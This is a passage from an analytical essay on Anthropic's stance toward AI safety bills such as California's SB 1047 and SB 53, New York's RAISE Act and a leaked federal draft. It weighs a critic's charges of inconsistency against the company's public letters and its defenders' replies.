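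Hatfield-Dodds did not name odds. He replied that he was not sure what the bet would settle, and that "what fraction good vs bad" was a strange way to summarise either letter. He thought most careful readers would find both letters supportive of new regulation in principle, and was open to a bet on that. That bet would not have settled the argument either, because a company can support regulation in principle and still decline to support the bill before the governor.

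Samin had backed the bill for reasons close to the company's analysis. He expected the provisions Anthropic disliked to impose real costs, and to make this bill less likely to pass and similar laws less likely to pass and last elsewhere. He still concluded, as Anthropic could have written to Newsom, that the core of the bill was important and urgent enough, and the drawbacks manageable enough, to support passing it.

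### Objections to Samin's account

The most detailed criticism of Samin's November 2025 post came from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who disclosed that about two thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares. Ngo agreed that Anthropic had done "various shady things" and that it was useful to collect them in one place. But he thought Samin had written the post to lower trust in the company rather than to work out what was happening inside it. He found it hard to separate Samin's evidence from his inferences, or to tell what standard Samin was applying. He wrote that a fair critic would ask when leaders had deceived people and when they had just changed their minds. He advised treating the post as a compilation of links and ignoring most of the story built around them.

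Samin asked for examples of anything unfair and offered to correct them. One of Ngo's examples was the claim that Anthropic was now basically as focused on selling products as OpenAI. The claim could be about staff, computing power or executives' time, or it could just mean that both companies have products. Samin replied more broadly that a conclusion can be blunt and still true, and that he had held the post to the standards of journalism. He did correct some things. When a reader questioned a quotation from an Anthropic employee, Samin checked, learned that it was another person's recollection of a conversation, and deleted it with an apology.

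Ngo's criticism applies well to the passages on SB 1047. Samin mixed the contents of a public letter, a private account of Amazon's influence and his own theory of Anthropic's motives, and stated them all with the same confidence. Hatfield-Dodds went further, saying that he had a lot of non-public information pointing the other way and that several of the post's citations came from people he knew had lied about Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check his claims or Samin's sources.

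In a separate thread, a commenter who defended Anthropic went through the three charges, rating the first, that it had watered the bill down, as "complicated" and the other two as false. In this commenter's view, Anthropic was trying to turn a strong bill that could not pass into a weaker one that could, and Newsom vetoed it anyway. Another commenter asked how the company's leaders could have been so sure that the stronger bill was hopeless, and whether firm support from one of about three major developers would have made so little difference. The reply was that politics at this level takes expertise and a lot of specific context, which amounts to asking outsiders to defer.

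The veto suggests that the strategy was mistaken. Newsom's stated objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost. Anthropic had never asked the legislature to change that, and weakening the enforcement provisions did not address it. The weakening may have won votes in the legislature, but the Assembly passed the bill by three to one, with votes to spare. No one knows whether a plain endorsement would have persuaded Newsom. A year later, KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* suggested that the company's backing might help convince him to sign SB 53. If so, its backing would probably have had some influence in 2024 too.

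### Who turned people against the bill?

Samin also objected to how Anthropic explained the opposition to the bill. He wrote that the company blamed the bill for being "insufficiently clean" instead of blaming the campaign by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. He overstated the company's position. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill had attracted so much opposition "in part" because its supporters took too long to worry about unnecessary burdens.

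Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August 2024, the firm said that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the United States' lead in technology (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). Mowshowitz agreed with Samin that most of the vocal opposition could be traced to business interests, particularly this firm. Alexander saw the firm as one of several forces against the bill.

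The reactions to the August amendments support both explanations. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said that later versions had resolved his two main concerns. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst who had thought the bill went too far, now called it "very reasonable". Both had objected to particular provisions, as Anthropic said. But the congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and the policy writer Dean Ball acknowledged that the bill was considerably better and still opposed it. Mowshowitz concluded that Ball would have found reasons to oppose any similar California bill. The amendments won over some independent critics, but these were not the people with the most influence over Newsom.

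### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, this time using the word "endorsing" in the headline. The endorsement is the best evidence against the broad version of Samin's charge, that the company says it wants regulation and then opposes it. According to KQED, Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill, while large business and technology groups were still opposed.

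Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 in 2025 is weaker evidence against the narrower charge that Anthropic supports only laws that require little of it. In August 2024, Anthropic had told Newsom that any law on frontier AI must include transparency and incentives to make safety plans effective, and must minimize collateral damage. It warned that with transparency alone, companies could publish very weak plans and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". It suggested stronger liability, among other remedies. SB 53 creates no new liability for harm, and by Anthropic's 2024 standard it lacked most of the incentives a law needed.

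Amodei had already moved in this direction. In a 2025 op-ed he opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic simply wanted to keep states from regulating AI. But he also wrote that state laws should be "narrowly focused on transparency". Samin correctly pointed out that this would rule out even the version of SB 1047 that Anthropic had promised to support, as well as the mandatory audits Amodei had recommended to the US Senate in July 2023.

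Anthropic's response to New York's RAISE Act fits Samin's account best. Jack Clark, a co-founder who leads the company's policy work, wrote that the bill could bring multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which was "a real risk to smaller companies". The bill applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power. Samin called Clark's statement a lie. Clark may have meant the smaller of the frontier developers, and Samin offered no direct evidence of what Clark knew. But the year before, Anthropic had rejected the same argument about SB 1047, which had a similar threshold, when it told Newsom that the bill would largely exempt "smaller players".

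The evidence on federal law is mixed. Citing unnamed sources, Samin reported that Clark urged California congressman Jay Obernolte in December 2024 to have Congress override state AI laws. A commenter replied that this was impossible to judge without knowing what Obernolte already planned, and doubted that Clark had brought him the idea. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would override some state laws, and that Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 2026).

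The draft makes Samin's report about Obernolte more believable but does not confirm it. The draft also went beyond transparency: it would have let the government block a model, which neither SB 53 nor Anthropic's 2024 proposal clearly allowed. But the government would first have had to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and Anthropic had asked California for much the same limit in July 2024. As in California, safety advocates said the company's version was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.
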